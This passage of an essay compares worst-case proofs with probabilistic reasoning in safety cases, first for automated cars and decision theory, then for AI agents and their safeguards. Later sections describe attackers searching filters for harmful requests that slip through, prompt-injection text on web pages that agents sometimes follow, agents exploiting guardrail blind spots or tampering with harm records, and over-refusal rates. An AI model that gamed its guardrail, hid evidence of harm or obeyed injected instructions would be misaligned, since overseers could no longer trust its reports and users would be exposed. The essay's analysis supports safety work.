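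The regulation is much stricter about a car that was already in front. The system must avoid a collision even if that car brakes as hard as it physically can. The difference makes sense because the following car can allow for harder braking by keeping a longer gap, whereas in a cut-in the other driver chooses the gap. According to IEEE's 2022 overview, a German rule does set a limit, letting the system assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². In the example above, that would require a gap of about 123 metres.

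The regulation offers models of a competent and careful human driver to separate preventable from unpreventable cases. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated car therefore has to prevent only what such a driver could, and only when others behave in foreseeable ways.

The cut-in conditions come from the regulation's 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a running list of changes, shows supplements adopted up to June 2025 that deal with other matters, such as where heavy vehicles may change lanes. It also records a May 2026 UK proposal to reword the general requirement while keeping the words "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

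In June 2026 the UN also adopted a regulation for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case. According to UN News (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor and report its performance on the road. That monitoring could show how often other drivers exceed the assumed bounds.

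### Checking each plan against what others may legally do

Engineers can't verify a car's safety in every traffic situation before the car is sold. Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* therefore proposes that the car verify each planned trajectory while it drives. The check allows for measurement errors, disturbances to the car's motion and the possible future behaviour of other road users. If the check covers exactly the behaviour that traffic rules permit, those rules determine which choices the opponent has.

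*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the idea to cars whose decisions come from a large language model. The language model receives a written description of the scene and ranks possible actions, such as stopping in the current lane. The software translates each action into a temporal-logic formula and combines it with formalised traffic rules. It then calculates which states the car could reach without touching any area that another road user might occupy. It selects the highest-ranked action for which this set stays non-empty throughout the planning period. If no action qualifies, or the language model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

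In simulations, the system provided actions that were provably safe even in dense traffic and, where possible, lawful. This safety doesn't depend on trusting the language model, just as a verified envelope removes the need to trust the neural network inside it. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the predictions of how other cars will move. Some of their tests used sets of possible movements for those cars. Others used only the most likely movement, so they don't guarantee safety if a driver does something else.

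The exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible to compute, so the software uses a slightly larger one. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible. If it isn't, a safe trajectory probably exists, but the calculation doesn't prove it. A safety case should therefore rely on a check of the final trajectory and on the fail-safe plan, not on the ranking step alone.

### A prediction or a rule?

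The assumption that the front car will not brake harder than 8 m/s² can be a prediction about drivers, or a rule that puts a driver at fault for breaking it. Critics of bounded worst cases can object that the models mix the two.

If the bound is meant to predict how road users behave, it needs evidence, and some researchers think the evidence is against it. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) argues that RSS and similar methods make assumptions about other agents that "do not hold in practice". The bound can also be read as a rule for how road users should behave, in which case it reflects what a society accepts. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, and measurements of braking cannot settle where that line should be.

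The two readings often conflict. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² for a child has done nothing wrong. If the car behind has kept the 111-metre gap and brakes at only 4 m/s², it can hit the front car at about 7 metres per second. The follower has obeyed the formula, and none of the five rules forbids hard braking, so under the model nobody is to blame for the crash. Reckless cutting-in, by contrast, is clearly blameworthy but common.

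Hasuo's explanation of RSS shows how easy it is to confuse the two readings. The model excludes the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, because nobody would hold the following car responsible. Hasuo points out that the argument for excluding a reckless cut-in has the same form. A court may well treat the two cases alike, but they are very different for a safety engineer, because reckless cut-ins will injure people every year.

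Hasuo also provides the best reply to the objection. Safety is often unachievable without some limit on what others do, so the limits work as contracts between road users. Each car's designers may assume that others keep the contract, and must prove that their own car does. Among automated cars, the rule can then make the prediction true. Human drivers will still break the contract, and Hasuo accepts that RSS will not eliminate accidents. But fault would then lie with whoever broke the contract, which matters to manufacturers facing unpredictable liability.

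The fifth rule of RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can, even after somebody has broken the contract. The car that kept only 55 metres would hit the front car if it braked at 4 m/s², but at 8 m/s² it would stop with about 12 metres to spare.

This answer works well for liability but is incomplete for injuries. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes RSS as guaranteeing that a vehicle will not be held responsible for an accident, rather than that no accident will happen. A safety case claiming that few people will be hurt has to treat the prediction that drivers will stay within the bound as a separate claim, with data on how often they exceed it and how bad the resulting crashes are.

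Collecting that data is more practical than proving safety by test driving alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Records of how hard people brake remain valid after a software update, unless the new software makes people drive differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator validated with one driving policy may miss how people react to another. A bound measured around human drivers could fail around automated ones for the same reason.

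## Probabilities and sets of probabilities in place of an opponent

Records of braking show how often people brake hard, as well as how hard they can brake. A worst-case proof uses only the hardest braking and assumes that it may come at any moment. An engineer who trusts the frequencies can calculate the probability of a crash instead. If there are too few records to trust the frequencies, the engineer can take a set of probabilities, any of which may be the true one, and calculate the highest probability of a crash over the set.

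### Four rules and one ladder

Statisticians and economists developed the main rules for such decisions in the mid-twentieth century. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a man who is about to use a ladder but suspects it may be dangerously defective. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for him.

| | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
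| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 |

Under Abraham Wald's maximin rule, he chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −1 if he buys and −10 if he keeps the old ladder, so he buys.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture in 1951. Each act gets the score

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the man picks for himself. The old ladder scores 11α − 10, so he uses it only if α is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Hurwicz also showed that a few innocent-looking axioms force a decision-maker to ignore everything between the best and the worst case. A route on which a robot hurts someone in one of a hundred possible situations then ranks level with a route on which it does so in ninety-nine. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the axioms become contradictory if we also require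 people to prefer an act that is never worse than another and sometimes better.

Savage's own version of the rule looks at regret, the gap between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the ladder is defective, using it costs 9 more than buying. If it is sound, buying costs 2 more than using it. The man picks the act with the smaller maximum regret, so he buys. (Savage also lets him randomise. Buying with probability 9/11 lowers the maximum expected regret to about 1.64.)

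Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a set C of probability distributions that the person considers possible. The person chooses the act a that maximises

min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

the lowest expected value of a over the set. Suppose the man knows from experience with similar ladders that between 1% and 10% are defective. The old ladder is worth 1 − 11p if the probability of a defect is p, which is −0.1 at worst. That beats −1, so he uses it.

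| Rule | New ladder | Old ladder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −1 | −10 | New |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −1 | −4.5 | New |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 2 | 9 | New |
| Lowest expected value, defects 1–10% | −1 | −0.1 | Old |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is ordinary expected value if C contains a single distribution. It is maximin if C contains every distribution, because one of them puts all its weight on the worst case. The size of C therefore determines how cautious the rule is, and unlike Hurwicz's α, that size can depend on evidence about the ladder.

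Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences, since red and black in the second urn would both have to be less likely than one half. A set of probabilities can fit them if each bet is judged by its lowest probability in the set, because the lowest probabilities of red and black come from different members.

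### Nature is not an opponent

Wald's rule is mathematically close to the theory of two-person games, and Savage complains that people say it assumes a malevolent nature. Savage thinks this misunderstanding comes from confusing regret with plain bad outcomes. Savage defends the regret version for some purposes but calls the version based on plain outcomes "utterly untenable for statistics" because it can make evidence worthless.

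Suppose a test of the ladder gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective and the man follows the test, his expected result is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. He can guarantee −1 by ignoring the test and buying, so under maximin he ignores it. A more accurate test doesn't help unless it is perfect. The test is useful under the regret rule, because following it lowers his maximum expected regret to 0.45.

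A set of probabilities also changes with the test result. If we update each member of the set by Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the highest probability of a defect from 10% to about 0.6%. A failure raises it to about 68%, so the man buys a new ladder.

Savage thought the regret rule was at most a rule of thumb. One objection is that adding a new option can change the choice among the old ones, even if nobody takes the new option.

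In the proofs about robots and cars, test results can change the bounds on the opponent, but not how the proofs treat anything inside those bounds.

### Robust decision processes

A Markov decision process applies probabilities to a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

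In a robust Markov decision process, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over next states. An interval decision process, the simplest kind, has a lower and an upper limit on each probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces both ideas through artificial intelligence and formal verification, and notes that verification tools such as PRISM and Storm can solve these models.

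Let V(s) be the probability that a robot reaches its destination from state s without a collision. V is 1 at the destination and 0 after a collision. Elsewhere, the pessimistic value satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The optimistic twin replaces the minimum with a maximum:

V(s) = max over actions a of max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′).

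These are the demonic and angelic readings again, except that the other player now picks only the distribution, and the outcome is drawn at random from it. If P(s, a) contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, the pessimistic equation reduces to the ordinary worst case.

Suppose that the robot is at a junction and may drive straight on, with these possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value from there | Limits on probability | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
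|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through | 1 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Has to stop and wait | 0.9 | 0.05–0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Collides | 0 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

To find the pessimistic distribution, a computer first assigns every outcome its lower limit, which uses 0.66 of the probability. It then distributes the remaining 0.34, starting with the worst outcome and raising each outcome to its upper limit before moving to the next. The value of driving on is then 0.92. Starting with the best outcome instead gives 0.981. Suppose the robot could also take a detour that works with probability 0.95. It would take the detour if it planned with the pessimistic value and drive on if it planned with the optimistic one. The pessimistic value is the useful one for a safety case, because the true probability of success is at least that high if the limits are right.

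The standard methods also assume that an outcome possible under one distribution in the set is possible under all of them. They can handle a door that opens with probability between 0.01 and 0.9 without a separate fairness assumption, but a door that may be permanently locked requires different methods.

### Can the opponent choose again?

A coin comes up heads with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Somebody tosses it twice, and the bad event is heads followed by tails. What is the highest possible probability of the bad event?

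If p is the probability of heads on the first toss and q on the second, the bad event has probability p(1 − q). If the coin's bias is fixed, q equals p, and the probability is at most 0.25, reached at p = 0.5. If the bias may change between tosses, the opponent picks p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which raises the probability to 0.81. The optimistic answer, the lowest possible probability, is 0.09 for a fixed bias and 0.01 for a changing one.

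The pessimistic equation gives the second answer, 0.81, whichever coin the modeller meant. Solving it backwards finds the worst bias for the second toss and then the worst bias for the first, without requiring the two biases to be equal.

This is correct if the set of probabilities is rectangular, meaning that the choice at one state and action doesn't restrict the choice at any other. The name fits a plot of p against q, where the possible pairs fill a square if the opponent can choose freely and lie on its diagonal if the bias is fixed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the rectangular extension of a set as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension of the diagonal is the whole square, so a tool that assumes rectangularity analyses a much stronger opponent than the modeller described.

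An opponent can also gain by changing its choice from step to step, even without seeing the current state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system with two states earns a point whenever it stays where it is. The opponent can send it to either state, or to each with some probability. By alternating between the states, the opponent makes the system move at every step, so it never earns anything. The system does earn points if the opponent has to make the same choice every time.

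For a rectangular set, though, it makes no difference whether the opponent must repeat its choice when the system returns to the same state. Suilen and colleagues attribute this result to Iyengar. The distribution that was worst on the first visit is still worst on the next, so the opponent gains nothing by changing it. In the coin example, the first toss belongs to the state before the first head and the second toss to the state after it, and the restriction to a single bias links the two.

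It can also matter whether the opponent sees the controller's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues describe a choice between two actions whose risks are linked, so that whatever makes one worse makes the other better. An opponent who sees the action can reduce the expected reward to 55, while one who must choose beforehand can reduce it only to 75.

Modellers often accept the stronger opponent because the calculation is easier. For convex sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the set is rectangular, but is NP-hard in general if it isn't. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, this kind of step-by-step equation works only for rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that dropping rectangularity makes the results less conservative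 but the problems harder.

An engineer can safely use 0.81 as an upper bound for a coin of fixed bias, although it is more than three times the correct figure of 0.25. Using 0.25 when the bias can change is dangerous. That figure may be right for a manufacturing tolerance, which stays the same for the life of a part, but it would be wrong for the grip of a floor that is wet in some places and dry in others.

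Rectangularity also affects whether the system can learn. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which leads to a reward. If the reward is always behind the same door, the robot needs only one attempt to find out which. If an opponent may move the reward each time, the robot can do no better than choose at random and succeed half the time. Grand-Clément shows that a controller gains nothing from remembering the past if the opponent can choose again after seeing each state. Rectangular models are therefore a poor fit for a system meant to become less cautious as it gathers evidence.

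### Worst cases over plausible theories

Such a system can instead consider complete theories of how its environment works, assume that one of them is true throughout, and rule out theories that don't fit the data.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent of this kind. It gives each theory a probability and updates these probabilities as observations come in. At each step it selects theories, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of the selected theories is highest. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a set that changes with the evidence. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

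Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β high enough, the agent probably never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. Suppose nobody has ever released a certain chemical. For every theory that fits the data, there is another that agrees with it until the release and then predicts no reward ever again. No observation before the release can count against this second theory, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the group and avoids the release. The designers don't need to list the dangerous events. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

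The same caution applies to harmless novelties, such as a new medicine. The proof also assumes that one of the agent's theories is true, and comparing them all would take far more computing power than anyone has.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use pessimism for a narrower task. Their system estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that a guardrail can block the action if the risk is too high. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If only a minority correctly warns of harm, averaging all the members' estimates could hide that warning. Taking the highest estimate would be safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action.

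Savage had discussed a similar committee, in which people with different beliefs must jointly choose the act that minimizes the largest regret of any member. He called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it doesn't matter how many members hold an opinion, and expected its users to leave out opinions that almost everyone considers absurd. Bengio and colleagues deal with absurd opinions by weighting each theory by its plausibility. Their cautious theory is the one with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm.

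Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average risk is about 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average. The cautious theory, B, puts the risk at 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

If C is true, however, the real risk is 90% and the cautious estimate is much too low. The theorem allows this, because it guarantees that the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk only once the system has seen enough data, and only if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory had some plausibility at the start. Bengio and colleagues don't give a general figure for how much data is enough. For observations that depend on each other,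 they prove bounds that hold only with a certain probability, and the bounds get looser as that probability increases.

### Theories that leave things out

Both approaches have trouble if the true theory isn't on the list, which is likely when the world contains other people and machines as complicated as the system itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, addresses this with theories that describe only part of the world. For example, a theory might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. Such a theory corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the rest. The agent maximises its lowest expected value over the set, so it can exploit the pattern it knows without guessing the other digits.

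Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. An agent may plan a whole journey against the worst distribution in its set, but after the first junction a different distribution may be worst for the rest of the journey. If the agent switches to that distribution, it may abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching a constant b to each member of the set to record the expected payoff in the branches that did not happen. The agent then evaluates a plan with payoff f by the minimum of m(f) + b over the set, where m(f) is the plan's expected payoff in the branches that are still possible, weighted by their original probabilities.

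In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy studied how fast an agent can learn when each theory gives only a set of distributions for each decision. Nature may pick a different member of the set each time and may use the whole history to choose it. They worked out which classes of such theories an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, but did not try to make the learning computationally efficient.

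Other recent work is closer to engineering. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a team again led by Yoshua Bengio proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In *Assured Autonomy* (2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues proposed a test for AI systems that place orders, route vehicles or allocate hospital resources. Each system would be tested against the least favourable probability distribution in a set around the expected one. The paper presents a design and a research agenda but no trial of a complete system, so it does not show how large the set must be or whether a system that passes would still be useful.

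### When the chooser adapts

A probabilistic guarantee usually has the form "the probability of harm is at most ε". If other people's choices affect the outcome, the guarantee depends on how they behave while the system is running. Engineers usually have to estimate that behaviour from data collected earlier, and the behaviour may have changed since then, perhaps because of the system.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. This is weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, since a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The failure rate can also change while the software stays the same. If people learn that automated cars always give way, they may start to drive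 more aggressively around them, and the old rate would no longer apply.

Adaptation is a bigger problem when somebody is looking for failures. Suppose a filter on an AI system lets through one harmful request in 10,000 when testers pick requests at random. An attacker who can make 100,000 independent attempts is almost certain to find one that works and, if the filter always responds the same way, can then reuse that request every time. The measured rate was right for the testers' requests, but the attacker doesn't choose at random. The airship that flew safely through random gusts had the same weakness, even though no one was choosing the wind.

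The system itself can also adapt. An AI agent that must get its actions past a guardrail may settle on actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, even if such actions are rare. Bengio and colleagues raise the related possibility that an agent tampers with the evidence, so that the system records no harm even though harm has occurred.

Sets of probabilities solve part of this problem. In a rectangular model, the opponent may watch everything the system does and choose again at every step, and the pessimistic value still holds as long as each choice stays inside its set. Someone who secretly swaps coins between tosses can't push the probability of heads then tails above 0.81. The figure of 0.25 doesn't hold against that person, and neither does the guarantee of a theorem that assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution.

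But the sets often come from measurements of how people used to behave. If drivers cut in front of the car on 1% to 3% of trips during testing, a robust model with those limits covers any pattern of behavior that stays within them. It does not cover drivers who learn that the car will brake and start cutting in on 10% of trips. Monitoring can reveal the change, but only after enough trips to distinguish it from chance, and the guarantee does not hold in the meantime. A bound on how hard a car can brake is safer in this respect because it depends on the brakes, which drivers can change much less easily than their habits.

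## Whether an AI safety case should assume the worst

Drivers who learn that a car always brakes for them can change its failure rate without meaning to. Other people change a system's failure rate on purpose, by looking for whatever makes it fail. The main argument for adversarial models is about them:

1. A guarantee that covers every way a choice could go also covers the way it really goes.
2. Agents who search for failures make some of the uncontrolled choices around an AI system.
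3. Nobody can give a trustworthy probability for the outcome of such a search.
4. So a safety case has to resolve those choices adversarially.

Even if every step is sound, the conclusion applies only to choices made by agents who search for failures, so it gives no reason to model the weather as adversarial.

### Proofs against a superintelligent adversary

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) defend a strong version of the argument. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a machine-checkable proof of safety, and dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers to check a proof before acting. They write that verification "must provide safety against all actions by even a superintelligent adversary".

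One argument for relying on proofs is that a clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate what people believe, but cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use proofs written by an AI they don't trust. The proof checker for one large mathematical library takes only 300 lines of code.

Their other reason comes from Gödel's completeness theorem. If a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough malicious AI will exploit it.

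This inference works only if the axioms describe the system completely. Suppose they leave out how strong a robot's brakes are. Then it is impossible to prove that the robot stops before the wall, because a robot with weak brakes would hit it. But the real robot may have brakes strong enough that it can never hit the wall. We also can't conclude that a system is unsafe just because nobody has found a proof yet.

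A violation can also exist that no adversary is able to find. An attacker could break into a computer by guessing the 128-bit key that protects it, but at a billion guesses per second, the chance of finding the key within a year is about 1 in 10²². Tegmark and Omohundro present cryptography as the model for reasoning about adversaries. Cryptographers typically prove that an attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of success, assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

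Tegmark and Omohundro themselves accept such limits. They ask for precise models of what an adversary can do, concede that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device, and list proofs about probabilities among the problems to solve. Their position is easiest to defend if they assume limits on the adversary's physical reach but not on its cleverness.

### Is the real case in the model?

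A worst-case guarantee covers a real event only if the proof's model allows for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but that the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Even a proof that the filters caught every dangerous request would not have applied to the contractors' conversations before then.

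Every other kind of model has the same weakness as worst-case models. A failure rate measured on filtered conversations would have been just as irrelevant to the unfiltered ones, so the incident is no argument for preferring probabilities. But a proof may mislead people more than a measured rate would, because "for every request" is easy to mistake for "in every situation".

A model of uncontrolled choices can also include so many possibilities that no useful system passes, as when cars have to allow for completely hostile drivers. Software agents can become too cautious as well. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that the company deliberately tuned to be cautious about harmful tasks. In a standard test, the agent avoided needless refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the AI model it was built on.

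Protecting a system against attacks can make it worse at its ordinary work. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) cites a defence against manipulated images that lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%, making errors about ten times as common. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop warned in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) that if engineers overestimate the worst case, systems could become so cautious that they are less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

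Tegmark and Omohundro answer that human survival is worth much inconvenience and possibly enormous expense. This argument is persuasive for the first items on their list, nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, where refusing a command usually does much less harm than wrongly accepting one. It is much less persuasive for an assistant that books restaurants, and it doesn't help where the caution itself injures people.

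### Who searches for failures?

Some users do act adversarially. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, influence campaigns and fraud.

Deliberately searching for an AI system's weaknesses can expose ones that are barely noticeable in ordinary use. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The opponent won 97% of its games, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo is designed to withstand opponents, so most other AI systems are probably no harder to exploit.

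But most of what an AI system has to deal with is not looking for its weaknesses. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach and sort risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as it does against human ones. (Their fourth category covers harm from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact.)

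Even an adversarial model can underestimate natural disturbances. *Science of Safe AI* points out that research on attacks against vision systems often allows only small changes to an image, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or alterations to the scene. Fog can change an image far more than such a model allows.

A widely used system can fail often even when nobody is trying to make it fail. If an agent carries out ten million tasks a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times a day. This is a good reason to measure rare failures carefully, and the measured rate stays meaningful as long as nobody is steering tasks towards the failure.

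A search for a system's failures can happen without malice. A user who keeps rewording a refused request until the agent agrees is searching for a gap in its safeguards, perhaps for a good purpose. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be just a simple training procedure. If developers train a model to win a judge model's approval, the training rewards anything the judge wrongly approves. When engineers decide how to resolve a choice, they should therefore ask whether anything selects for the system's failures, not just whether anyone means harm.

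Developers' reports increasingly make these distinctions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses sabotage by the model separately from people's misuse of it to develop weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI published separate findings on how its GPT-6 Astra model resists malicious web content and on how often it takes destructive actions in ordinary browsing and office work.

Separate results for harmless and harmful requests can show a trade-off that a single score would hide. In a system card from the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. If most users are harmless, an average over all requests could make this look like an improvement.

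### Estimating an attacker's chances

A search for failures takes time, skill and access, and developers can collect evidence about all of these. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer might use such evidence to estimate the risk from attackers. In its hypothetical example, the attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if the attacker works on it for more than two weeks.

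The developer first pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and records how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts then estimate how long novices would be willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The developer uses these figures to calculate the expected harm with and without the AI assistant, and takes the difference as the risk the assistant adds.

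In this much simplified version with invented numbers, 200 novices make a serious attempt each year. Half give up after one month and the other half after four.

| Situation | Chance of success within one month | Chance of success within four months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take two months to evade | 0% | 2% | 2 |

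The assistant adds five successful attacks a year without safeguards and one with them. The safeguards are useful even though a patient attacker can defeat them, because many attackers aren't patient. A worst-case model would not count this benefit, since its attacker never gives up.

The estimate no longer holds if somebody publishes an easy evasion method that works for everyone. The two months shrink to almost nothing, and the assistant adds five successes a year again. To prepare for this, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep the red team working after release, pay for reports of new methods, and even buy methods on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. Their safety case is probabilistic, but it must also show that the risk would stay acceptable in a worst case where the safeguards suddenly stop working and the developer needs a month to respond.

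Several of the other assumptions are hard to check. The red team must be well motivated and more competent on average than the novices. The model must behave in the tests as it will in use. The developer must also show separately that the assistant adds no risk except by helping novices in the way the experts studied. That last claim excludes from the calculation the most capable attackers, whose chances are hardest to estimate.

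The evidence is often thinner than this method requires. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises usually end once harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it. Their reports also rarely include measurements of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as a web search, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating for attackers' greater effort by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or weakening the safeguards during the test. They add that researchers still don't know well enough how to estimate overall risk from the difficulty of an attack.

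The claim that nobody can give a trustworthy probability is therefore too strong when the adversary is a novice with limited means, but it remains plausible for a well-funded group or a highly capable AI. In those cases, the engineer can sometimes prove that a narrow property holds even in the worst case, for example that a device never acts without a valid authorisation.

When neither a probability nor a proof is available, the safety case has a gap. The engineer can't close it by assuming the attacker will fail, so the developer may have to restrict who can use the system.

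How much a developer needs to prove also depends on what the safety case claims. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI safety arguments rely more on statistics and on comparisons, such as "no worse than the existing system", than traditional engineering arguments do. The main claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that expected harm stays below a threshold. A worst-case proof can rule out one route to harm, but the developer still needs probabilities to add up the expected harm from the others.

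### Six choices around one agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and read a user's files. At least six kinds of uncontrolled choice affect whether it does harm, and the arguments above support treating them differently.

| Uncontrolled choice | Resolution | What the safety case has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user's requests | Adversarial, within limits on access, time and skill | The limits on the attacker |
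| An ordinary user's requests and approvals | Probabilistic | How often people ask for risky things or overlook mistakes |
| Text on web pages | Adversarial | Limits on the harm the agent can do when fooled |
| Tool failures | Adversarial for safety, probabilistic for finishing the task | The list of possible faults |
| Numerical noise | Covered if the proof allows every model output | The restrictions around the model |
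| The model's own decisions | Adversarial for severe harm, probabilistic for everyday mistakes | The restrictions, and the tests of ordinary behaviour |

A malicious user chooses every request and can try again after each refusal, so the agent's average behaviour is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also makes a cautious assumption about the model itself. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards for that level of capability anyway.

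An ordinary user wants the task to go well. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator on 100 tasks like those it expected from real users. Operator made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Because the sample is small, the long-run rate of these more serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

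OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important actions reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. This safeguard relies on the user choosing in the system's favour, which is reasonable because the user wants the right outcome and can reject a wrong one. In an adversarial model, the user would approve everything, so confirmations would seem useless. The engineer still needs to measure how attentive users are, since someone who has approved fifty correct emails may not read the next one. Confirmations really are useless against a malicious user, and the ChatGPT agent card doesn't list them among the safeguards against harmful requests.

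A safety case should treat text on web pages as adversarial, even though most pages are harmless. Anyone can publish instructions meant to mislead an agent and put them where agents are likely to look. In one of OpenAI's tests, based on attacks its red teams had found, ChatGPT agent ignored such instructions 95% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In a harder test, the agent resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and reveal private data.

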